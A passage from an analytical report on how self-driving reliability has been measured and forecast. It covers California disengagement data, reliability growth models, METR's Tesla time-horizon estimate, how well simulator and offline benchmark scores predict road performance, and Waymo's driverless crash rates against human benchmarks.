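The disengagement record also omits much successful driverless operation. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies need not report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit, which they need to run a commercial service. Once Waymo trusted its cars enough to run them commercially in an area, their commercial miles there no longer counted, leaving only test miles in the record. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that test miles fell from over 9 million to 4.5 million in the year to November 2024.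 Cruise's withdrawal and Waymo's move to commercial service probably explain much of the fall. It doesn't mean that fewer driverless cars were on the road, because the total excludes commercial miles.

Generous reporting rules make a company look better than it is, while harder routes and the loss of its easiest miles make it look worse. The stall after 2018 is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars stopped improving. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020, when its California test cars averaged about 30,000 miles per disengagement, so someone who expected the launch only at 500,000 would not have predicted it.

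California's replacement for these reports may give future forecasters data that depend less on company judgement. In February 2026 the DMV proposed that companies report hard braking during testing, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared, on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. An accelerometer can measure this without anyone deciding whether the event was important. But hard braking isn't always a mistake, and the new counts won't continue the old series.

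### Could a better model have predicted it?

The two-point forecast was based on the assumption that reliability improves with time. Reliability growth models relate it to testing instead, and four groups of researchers have applied such models to the California reports.

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, compared two of them. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate falls by the same percentage with every failure found. If $\mu$ is the number of failures so far, the rate is $\lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}$, where $\lambda_0$ is the starting rate and $\theta$ sets how fast it falls. Over $T$ miles of testing, this gives

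$$\mu(T) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta T), \qquad \lambda(T) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\theta T}$$

After a lot of testing, the rate is nearly proportional to $1/T$. The model then behaves like the heavy tail with $a = 1$, in which each nine takes the same number of fixes but ten times the total mileage. Merkel's other model, the Gompertz, has an S shape. It assumes testers find failures slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the failures run out.

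Merkel used monthly totals up to late 2017 from Waymo, covering about 1.4 million miles, and Cruise, covering about 141,000 miles. He measured the typical gap between each model's cumulative count of disengagements and the actual count. The gap for the Musa-Okumoto model was 2.5 at both companies, while the gap for the Gompertz model was 5.7 at Waymo and 7.6 at Cruise.

He then tested the models as forecasts by fitting them to the first two thirds of the months and comparing them with the full record. The fitting procedure couldn't find plausible parameter values for the Gompertz model. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts had errors of 2.9 for Waymo and 2.8 for Cruise, hardly worse than the fit to all the data. They underestimated disengagements for Waymo and overestimated them for Cruise.

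That result is less impressive than it looks, because Waymo had only 63 of its 528 disengagements in the final third of the months, roughly 2017. A forecaster who predicted none for that year would have been only 12 percent off on the cumulative total. Merkel also compared the forecasts with the whole record, so his error figures probably include the months he had used for fitting.

The later reports allow a harder test. When fitted to the two reports used for the fourfold forecast, the Musa-Okumoto model gives a starting rate of 3.26 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which falls by about 0.7 percent with each disengagement. The table compares both forecasts with the miles per disengagement that Waymo reported.

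| Year | Reported | Fourfold gain every year | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | 21,000 | 8,800 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 87,000 | 14,000 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 360,000 | 23,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 | 1.5 million | 31,000 |
| 2021 | 7,900 | 6.1 million | 41,000 |

From the same information, the Musa-Okumoto model's predictions stay within a factor of two of the actual results for four years. The comparison favors the model, since the calculation uses the miles Waymo went on to drive, which nobody knew in January 2017. Still, its long-range forecast would have been sobering, because it predicts 500,000 miles per disengagement only after 72 million miles of testing. At Waymo's 2016 pace in California, that much testing would have taken more than a century.

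The heavy-tail exponent $a$ can also be estimated directly from the same reports. Between the middle of the 2015 period and the middle of 2018, Waymo's total test mileage in California grew 9.6-fold and its miles per disengagement grew 8.9-fold, so $a = \log 8.9/\log 9.6 \approx 0.96$. Ending in 2020 instead gives 1.05. Both are far above the 0.4 that Perrone assumed, although his exponent is for deaths and this one is for disengagements. But ending in 2021 gives 0.56, so a single year with a new vehicle nearly halves the estimate. The calculation also leaves out Waymo's simulations and its driving in Arizona, where companies didn't have to disclose disengagements, as Merkel points out. If that work grew faster than the California mileage, the true exponent is lower.

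Zhao and colleagues ran the most careful test of forecasts. They doubted that anyone could choose the right model in advance, so they ran eight on Waymo's data. After each disengagement, every model forecast the distance to the next one, and the researchers checked whether the actual distances were distributed as the model's probabilities implied. The DMV data contained only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points along the miles driven that month. They repeated the random placement to see whether it affected the results.

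Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The Goel-Okumoto model, in which all faults are equally common, was too optimistic, and the Musa-Okumoto model had the best-calibrated probabilities. This is some evidence that Waymo's faults varied widely in how often they occurred, as in a heavy-tailed distribution. The researchers then used each model's past errors to correct its next forecast, which removed most of the bias and brought the models' forecasts closer together. Even after correction, Goel-Okumoto was still more optimistic than the other models, and it was less accurate than them from about the 400th disengagement.

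Their final estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, the average distance is the median divided by $\ln 2$, or 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo reported an average of 11,017 miles for 2018. This counts as a successful forecast only if their data ended before 2018. They describe 51 months of testing, which would include 2018, but their 528 disengagements match Waymo's total up to November 2017. In either case, they tested forecasts of the next disengagement, not of reliability several years ahead.

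Min and colleagues had better data, because from December 2017 the reports gave the date of each disengagement. They studied Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI over two years, fitting three standard growth models and a flexible curve that could follow any pattern of improvement. They made no forecasts. For Waymo, the Gompertz model fitted best of the three standard models, but by a negligible margin. The flexible curve fitted clearly better than all three, so Waymo's progress was less steady than the standard models allowed.

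A good fit to those two years did not make a model accurate for later ones. Extending their Gompertz curve for Waymo gives about 25,000 miles per disengagement in mid-2020, close to what Waymo reported. For 2021 it gives 57,000 miles, and for 2025 about 2 million, a hundred times the reported figure. In 2019, the fit alone would have given a forecaster little basis for choosing between this curve and the Musa-Okumoto model, which predicts much slower improvement.

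Zoox averaged 1,700 miles per disengagement over those two years, and Min and colleagues found no improvement in its rate, though they had only 58 disengagements to analyze. By 2025 Zoox was reporting 36 times that distance between disengagements. Waymo's disengagement rate had roughly halved over the same two years, but its reported distance between disengagements in 2025 was only 1.6 times its average for that period. Ranking the two companies by their early progress would have put their later gains in the wrong order, at least by this measure.

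Jäger and colleagues studied individual causes of disengagements in Waymo's San Francisco cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. Like Min and colleagues, they didn't test any forecasts. For cars that started between December 2020 and November 2021, disengagements from software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then fell sharply after about six months. This fits Waymo's account of a new vehicle that caused trouble at first. A power law, the kind of curve the heavy-tail formula produces, fitted so badly that they ruled out forecasting with it.

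After a car's first 100 days or so, perception failures occurred at a nearly constant rate of one every four years per car, and they became more frequent in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. Jäger and colleagues didn't know which software each car was running, so they couldn't separate the effect of updates from that of new routes. But perception failures hadn't become less frequent between 2016 and 2017 either. A forecaster who extrapolates from the total assumes that failures with causes that are hard to fix will decline as fast as the others, which didn't happen in either period.

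### Tesla's owners as testers

Tesla's users keep a separate record of how its driver assistance performs. The best-known estimate based on that record is in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR is a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, mainly by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. For driving, METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

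The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines owner surveys with records from two independent apps. METR dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and gave the two kinds of road equal weight. It converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles per hour in town and 60 on the highway. It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by $\ln 2$ to get the time horizon, the length of drive that the system would complete half the time. A car that disengages once an hour on average therefore has a time horizon of about 42 minutes.

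METR found that Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, so each nine would take about five and a half years. Driving progressed more slowly than any other field METR examined, but METR found no sign of a slowdown in any field, including driving. Taken at face value, this supports Karpathy's view that each nine takes about as long as the last. However, his figure of two or three nines in five years is two to three times as fast as METR's rate. He may have been counting different failures or describing an earlier, easier period.

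The tracker's data come from volunteers who choose when to turn the system on. METR warns that they may use it only where they know it can cope, which would make it look more reliable than it is. If that habit stayed the same, it would raise every year's figure by a similar factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, but a change in the habit would distort the estimate of progress. As owners come to trust a new version, they may try it on streets they used to drive themselves, and the tracker would then understate the improvement. If owners instead learn which junctions to avoid, the tracker would overstate it.

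METR thought a bigger problem was that it had measured Tesla rather than Waymo, which was probably far ahead but didn't publish the data the calculation needed. The California reports can't replace that data, because the rate they give depends on the years chosen. Waymo's figures amount to one added nine of reliability every 8.4 years from 2015 to 2025, but one every 3.6 years from 2015 to 2020. METR's estimate for Tesla lies between the two.

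## Do better scores on recorded or simulated driving predict fewer failures on the road?

Road records build up slowly, and their trend depends on which years and companies are chosen. Researchers therefore judge most new driving software by scores they can compute in hours, from recordings or in a simulator. If those scores predicted crashes, a forecaster could measure progress years before the road data arrived.

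### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses a recording of a person driving. The software receives the sensor data from one moment and plans a path for the next few seconds. The tester measures how far that path is from the one the person took, then moves on to the next recorded moment. The plan never moves the car, so the car starts each new moment where the human driver put it.

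In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car a fraction of a second along the planned path, updates the scene, and passes it back to the software for another plan. The score usually depends on whether the car collides with anything or leaves the road, and on its progress along the route. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of that name, describes two versions of the test. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a vehicle behind may drive straight into it. In the reactive version, a driving model controls the other road users.

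Suppose a car with a wheelbase $L$ of 2.8 metres is on a straight road at 25 miles per hour ($v$ = 11.2 metres per second), and its software holds the front wheels 0.1 degrees too far to the left. With that angle $\delta$ in radians, the car's sideways drift after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$y = \frac{v^2\,\delta}{2L}\,t^2 \approx 0.039\,t^2 \text{ metres}$$

The car drifts 4 centimetres after one second and 60 after four. If it has 90 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, it crosses the line in just under five seconds. An open-loop test would measure a steady error of 0.1 degrees, because the recorded car never drifts.

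A human driver would notice the drift and correct it. Software that learned from recordings of good driving may not, because few of those recordings show a car half a metre off course, and its next plan may be worse than the last. If the steering instead alternated between 0.1 degrees too far left and 0.1 degrees too far right, the car would only wobble, although the average size of the error would be the same as if it always steered too far to one side.

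### Models that scored well and drove badly

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each model's squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of simulated trips it completed. Among the better-scoring half of the models, in a town they had not trained in, the correlation was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives with deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they also included views from two side-facing cameras. Both additions test the model on what a car's camera sees when the car is off course.

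Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake in a turn hardly changes the average over a whole drive.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that one kind of score could rise while the other fell. They tested planners, the software that chooses the car's path, on nuPlan, which scores them from 0 to 100.

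| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM: follows the lane and the car ahead by fixed rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open: learned from human driving | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed: simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM lost open-loop points for harmless choices, such as taking a different lane from the human driver. PDM-Open predicted the human's path well, but in closed-loop tests its small errors accumulated, and in one example it drove off the road. When Dauner and colleagues reduced IDM's maximum acceleration, its open-loop score rose by 10 points, while its closed-loop score in traffic that reacted to it fell by 23.

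*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that the reacting traffic in nuPlan follows rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. That can't explain most of the gap, because IDM also beat PDM-Open by 26 points when the traffic only replayed its recorded movements.

A high closed-loop score isn't proof of safety either. In tests that replayed recorded traffic, PDM-Closed scored within a point of the human driver, but the simulator gave it the exact position of every nearby object, which no real car has. PDM-Closed also chose its plans with a formula much like nuPlan's scoring formula. The test was 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each, or less than five hours of driving.

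### Planning without looking at the road

Many researchers have tested planners on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a model that received no camera images or other information about the car's surroundings. It had only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned path was off by an average of 0.29 metres over the next three seconds. Two leading models that used cameras, VAD and UniAD, were off by 0.37 and 1.03 metres.

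The researchers followed common practice and derived the command from where the human driver went next, so it revealed part of the answer. They called their model an "impractical toy" that couldn't drive a real car. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14 percent against 0.19, but the difference was only two or three of 4,819 samples. Even if a model had no collisions in a test of that size, the $3/n$ rule for failure-free driving would show only that its collision rate was below one in 1,600 samples.

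Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path as well in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and still got an error of 0.35 metres. UniAD's error fell to 0.46 metres once its planner also received the car's own speed and motion. Without that information, UniAD did worse than a rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed, which was off by 0.83 metres. Straight driving makes up 73.9 percent of nuScenes, so predicting that the car will carry on as before is usually close.

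When Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, its plans hardly changed, though it could no longer detect anything around it. The researchers also found that paths planned by their own model without cameras crossed a curb 2.93 percent of the time, compared with 1.59 percent for UniAD, a difference that did not show up in the average error.

Some of the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results came from easy scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five models on more varied driving, and the open-loop test correctly identified the worst at closed-loop driving, a model built by Zhai and colleagues. It did not identify the best, since VAD had the lowest open-loop error but UniAD did best in the closed-loop test.

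### Do newer tests predict better?

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between the two kinds of test. The software plans once from a recorded scene, and a simple simulation follows that plan for four seconds while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time gap, C for comfort and EP for progress. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a serious crash reduces the score to zero.

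This score tracked closed-loop results on nuPlan better than the older open-loop score. The match improved when the researchers shortened the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to four, as one would expect if errors build up over time. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second stage, in which the software plans again from artificial views that depend on where its first plan led. The paper reports a strong correlation between this two-stage score and closed-loop scores on nuPlan.

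*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for eight models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The models' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90, but with only eight models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. There was no significant correlation for plain distance error across seven models.

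NAVSIM's collision term is the most relevant to road safety, but its correlation with the Bench2Drive score was only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the progress term. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth of the eight models on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. So the correlation of 0.90 is mostly evidence that NAVSIM can predict which models will complete a simulated route at a reasonable speed.

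These tests also measure reliability far below what a driverless car needs. The best of the eight models completed 70 percent of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, or about half a nine per route. On NAVSIM's collision term, the eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 percent, or roughly two nines per four-second scene. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have one police-reported crash for every 19 million four-second stretches of driving, or about seven nines. Even if the test scenes are much harder than ordinary driving, they compare models only on the first few nines, and a model's rank on those may be a poor predictor of whether it can reach seven.

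Measures that predict driving performance well on one test can also do poorly on another. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found two improved measures of steering error that each had a correlation of about 0.65 with completed trips. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested them on 82 variants of a newer model, using harder routes in CARLA and a score that also counted infractions, and found correlations of 0.22 and 0.56. Their new measure, which gives more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain, reached 0.69 and also beat NAVSIM's score. They optimised weights in its formula, which may account for part of its lead.

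Aich and colleagues then moved from the simulator to physical vehicles, a small indoor robot and a remote-controlled car. Their measure did best indoors, but on longer outdoor routes the plain average error in steering and speed control had a higher correlation with the driving score. They left tests on full-size cars to future work.

### What Waymo found by making its models bigger

Most of these studies compare models that differ in design, sensors and training, any of which could disrupt the relationship between the two scores. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, kept the design fixed by training 84 versions of one Waymo model, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The model predicts how the Waymo car and the road users around it will move. The training data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety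 drivers.

Its prediction error fell smoothly as the computing power used for training, $C$, increased. The best fit was a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is the error that remains however large $C$ becomes. The researchers also worked out how to divide a given amount of computing power. The best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$, so a developer with ten times the computing power should use a model 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents are a guide to spending, and neither gives the rate at which failures fall.

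For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly trained the models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations. Some other road users repeated their recorded movements, and others responded to the car. Models trained with more computing power failed in fewer scenes. This is good evidence that, for a single design, better prediction on recorded driving goes with better simulated driving. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing that this relationship does not hold across designs, but Waymo tested only one design.

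Failures in these simulations included collisions, but also getting much farther or much less far along the route than the human driver had, so the total could fall even if collisions did not. Baniodeh and colleagues also warn that their range of computing power, a little over a hundredfold, is too narrow to establish that closed-loop failures follow a power law.

Closed-loop failures also appeared to level off at a constant. If a model fails in 1,000 scenes and the constant accounts for 200 of those failures, extra computing power could cut failures by at most a factor of five, or 0.7 nines. The researchers suspect that the constants in their fits come mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified inputs. If so, a developer could lower them, but not just by enlarging the same model.

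### Average error and rare crashes

Suppose a model's planned path is off by half a metre in every scene except one in a million, where it is off by 20 metres and the car hits something. The average error is 0.50002 metres. Halving the error in ordinary scenes cuts the average by about half, but the car crashes as often as before. Fixing only the rare scene stops the crashes but lowers the average by just 0.004 percent.

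A fall in average error can also come with a much larger fall in crashes. Suppose a car's sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, and that it crashes when an error exceeds one metre. It then crashes about once in 16,000 tries. If all the errors shrink by half, it crashes about once in 800 trillion tries, a gain of nearly 11 nines. But if the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $1/x^2$, halving every error cuts crashes by a factor of four, or 0.6 nines. We can't tell these cases apart from the average error alone, and a heavy tail of rare situations makes the second much more likely than the first.

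More data on rare situations may help. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zheng and others trained models on 30,000 hours of driving and found large gains in benchmark scores when they increased the share of unusual scenes. Those gains don't show how much rarer crashes would become.

To show that a score predicts road failures, a developer would have to record it for several software versions before release, then count each version's crashes per mile on similar roads, with separate counts for injury crashes and deaths. If the older version had injury crashes at the human rate and the newer one had half as many per mile, the developer would need about 50 million miles with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The same test for fatal crashes would require more than 4 billion miles with each version. A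 large fleet could complete the injury test if the company kept each version running long enough.

The developer would also have to check the simulator by recreating real crashes and near misses in it and seeing whether the same software fails in the same places. Otherwise, simulated crashes might fall only because the software had adapted to the simulator's traffic.

None of the experiments on recorded and simulated driving tests whether scores predict crashes of full-size cars on public roads, so that link is still an assumption. The experiments compare scores with simulated driving or, in the work of Aich and colleagues, with small robots and toy-sized cars. In these comparisons, plain distance error ranks different designs poorly, though it improves along with simulated driving when a single design is made larger. NAVSIM's score ranks designs better, but the evidence comes from only a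 few models. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues called for a study with real vehicles. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes scores like NAVSIM's as "proxy evidence" and recommends reporting them together with a reactive closed-loop test, which is itself a simulation.

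## How did driverless taxis get onto the road, and how reliable are they in 2026?

Driverless miles on public roads can show how often a car crashes with nobody at the wheel, which scores from recordings and simulators can't. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. They can't drive everywhere, but a taxi service can work without that ability. Waymo chooses where they operate, gives them overlapping sensors, and has them stop or request help when the software has low confidence in what to do.

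### Chosen streets, spare sensors and people on call

Restricting where and in what conditions a car drives can add nines to its reliability without any change to its software. If snow and mountain roads make up 1 percent of a car's miles but cause 90 percent of its failures, avoiding them cuts its failure rate almost tenfold. The cities in Waymo's crash data get little or no snow. Waymo's taxis also stayed off California's freeways until November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

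Expanding the operating domain takes time even when the car is ready. A map Waymo filed with the state shows a larger Northern California area that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. Waymo also needed approval for its passenger safety plan, which covered the new areas and a new vehicle, the Ojai. It applied in January 2026, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the plan on 14 August.

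Inside its domain, a Waymo car uses a detailed map that the company made in advance, so it doesn't have to work out every lane from scratch. It also carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Suppose the cameras miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the lidar does too. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if one camera miss in ten has a cause that also makes the lidar miss, both miss about one pedestrian in 10,000, and adding the lidar raises the detection rate from 99.9 percent to about 99.99 percent instead of 99.9999 percent.

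In an unusual situation, the car can request information about its surroundings from a remote assistance worker. The worker gives advice while the car keeps driving itself, unlike in remote operation, where a person controls the car from a distance. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of the design since the beginning and is part of the reason the service could grow. It also says an outside audit found its programme in line with industry best practice.

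The federal crash database uses one code for both remote driving and remote assistance. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that every crash with that code involved a Cruise car. Waymo's driverless crashes were coded as having no operator, although Waymo uses remote assistance too. The database therefore can't show how many crashes the remote staff prevent or cause, and Waymo's crash rate reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together. California's 2026 rules set new standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

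### When a possible crash becomes a delay

A car that stops safely when it is unsure avoids a crash but may not finish the trip. If a car meets something it can't handle every 1,000 miles, and recognises the problem and stops safely 99.9 percent of the time, it stops about once every 1,000 miles and makes a dangerous mistake once every million. On five-mile rides, one in 200 includes such a stop and one in 200,000 a dangerous mistake, which gives the car 2.3 nines for finishing a ride and 5.3 for safety. If remote staff get 95 percent of the stopped cars moving again, only one ride in 4,000 fails, and completion rises to 3.6 nines with no change to the driving software.

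A taxi company needs to be far more reliable at avoiding injuries than at completing rides. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). If it completed 99.9 percent of them, about 51 a day would fail, which would annoy people but might not threaten the business. The same rate for avoiding injury crashes would mean about 51 such crashes a day in one state.

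Stopping can also be dangerous, because other drivers may run into the stationary car. In 28 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes used to calculate the IIHS crash rate, the Waymo car was stationary just before the impact, though some of those cars were presumably waiting at lights. Waymo includes such collisions in its crash rates, but cases where a stopped car only blocks the road don't appear in any crash statistics.

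### Waymo's crash record

Waymo updates its crash figures as NHTSA releases new data. As of late November 2026, its latest published figures ran to June. The table compares them with those of Teoh and colleagues, who studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The last column gives the difference in nines, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the human crash rate to Waymo's.

| Kind of crash | Analysis | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Nines |
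|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.75 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 0.74 |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 1.3 |
| Any crash people would report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.5 |
| Injury crash people would report | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% | 0.73 |

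Waymo's cars were in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, which is 6.2 nines of reliability per mile. A prototype with three nines for the same kind of failure would have been more than three nines less reliable. But Waymo is ahead of human drivers on similar streets by less than one nine for most kinds of crash.

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that NHTSA requires. Its human benchmark uses mileage and police-reported crashes for passenger vehicles in the same counties. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles.

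Waymo then adjusts the human rate to include injury crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the human rate from 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 82 percent lower than the human rate instead of 74 percent lower. Waymo admits that the national estimate may not fit each city. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look a little safer than they are.

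The benchmark matters more when it comes to individual cities.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes, per million | Human benchmark, per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
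| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Most of the variation in the last column comes from the human benchmark, which varies much more between cities than Waymo's own rate does. San Francisco has the largest reduction and the most disputable benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high, even without its correction for unreported crashes. One reason is that the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use. Applying the correction to the IIHS rate raises it to 1.87. Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent below that, compared with 90 percent below Waymo's own corrected benchmark.

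### What the insurance institute did differently

Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each automated crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, so they didn't have to estimate how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. They started with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents on private property, those in which a human was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged that people would or might have reported 159, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars.

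The method is subjective, but the researchers' judgments would have to be badly wrong to change the main result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the researchers judged 17 percent of them reportable. Waymo would have matched the human rate only if the true share had been 55 percent.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, or 4 percent higher according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 38 times as many miles and show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

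From the same accounts, the researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle twice in two-vehicle crashes, while other drivers rear-ended them 13 times. Waymo's larger data set has the same pattern. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

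A robotaxi company can't fix other people's driving, which limits how far better software can cut these crashes. An example on Waymo's safety page gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The latest totals imply 45 more in the following 200 million, so the rate per mile roughly halved. If the heavy-tail formula applied, its exponent $a$ would be about 0.37, close to the 0.4 that Perrone assumed and far below the 0.96 from Waymo's early disengagements. But this is weak evidence about the tail, because crashes that others cause would slow the decline even if Waymo's own faults were disappearing quickly, and the mix of cities also changed.

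### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has a stake in the result of its own analysis. The IIHS study is a useful check because insurers fund the institute, but it isn't fully independent of Waymo. Both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", but they think the comparison is still legitimate because it shows what happens when the cars replace human driving as it is now. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

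Waymo's taxis are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment, but the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. In an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

Driverless cars are often empty, which reduces the number of people who can be injured in a crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 IIHS crashes had no one inside. An injury was known or possible in 21 of the 64 crashes. If crashes with empty cars had involved injuries as often as those with occupied cars, the number would have been about 29, which would still put Waymo far below the human rate. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its crashes with airbag deployment are down by as much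 as its injury crashes.

The empty driving is a separate problem for the comparison, because people who drive their own cars don't need the car to come and pick them up. According to Hubbard, Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. If that held everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles it drives with a passenger, which is about 65 percent below the human benchmark instead of 82 percent. Human taxi and ride-hail drivers also drive empty miles, so this adjustment is too harsh if the passenger would otherwise have called one of them.

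Crash rates also leave out harm that happens without a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a copy of a Verge report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. A patient could die from such a delay, and neither table would count the death.

### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

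Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test whether its death rate is lower than human drivers', and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but that total covers many versions of the software.

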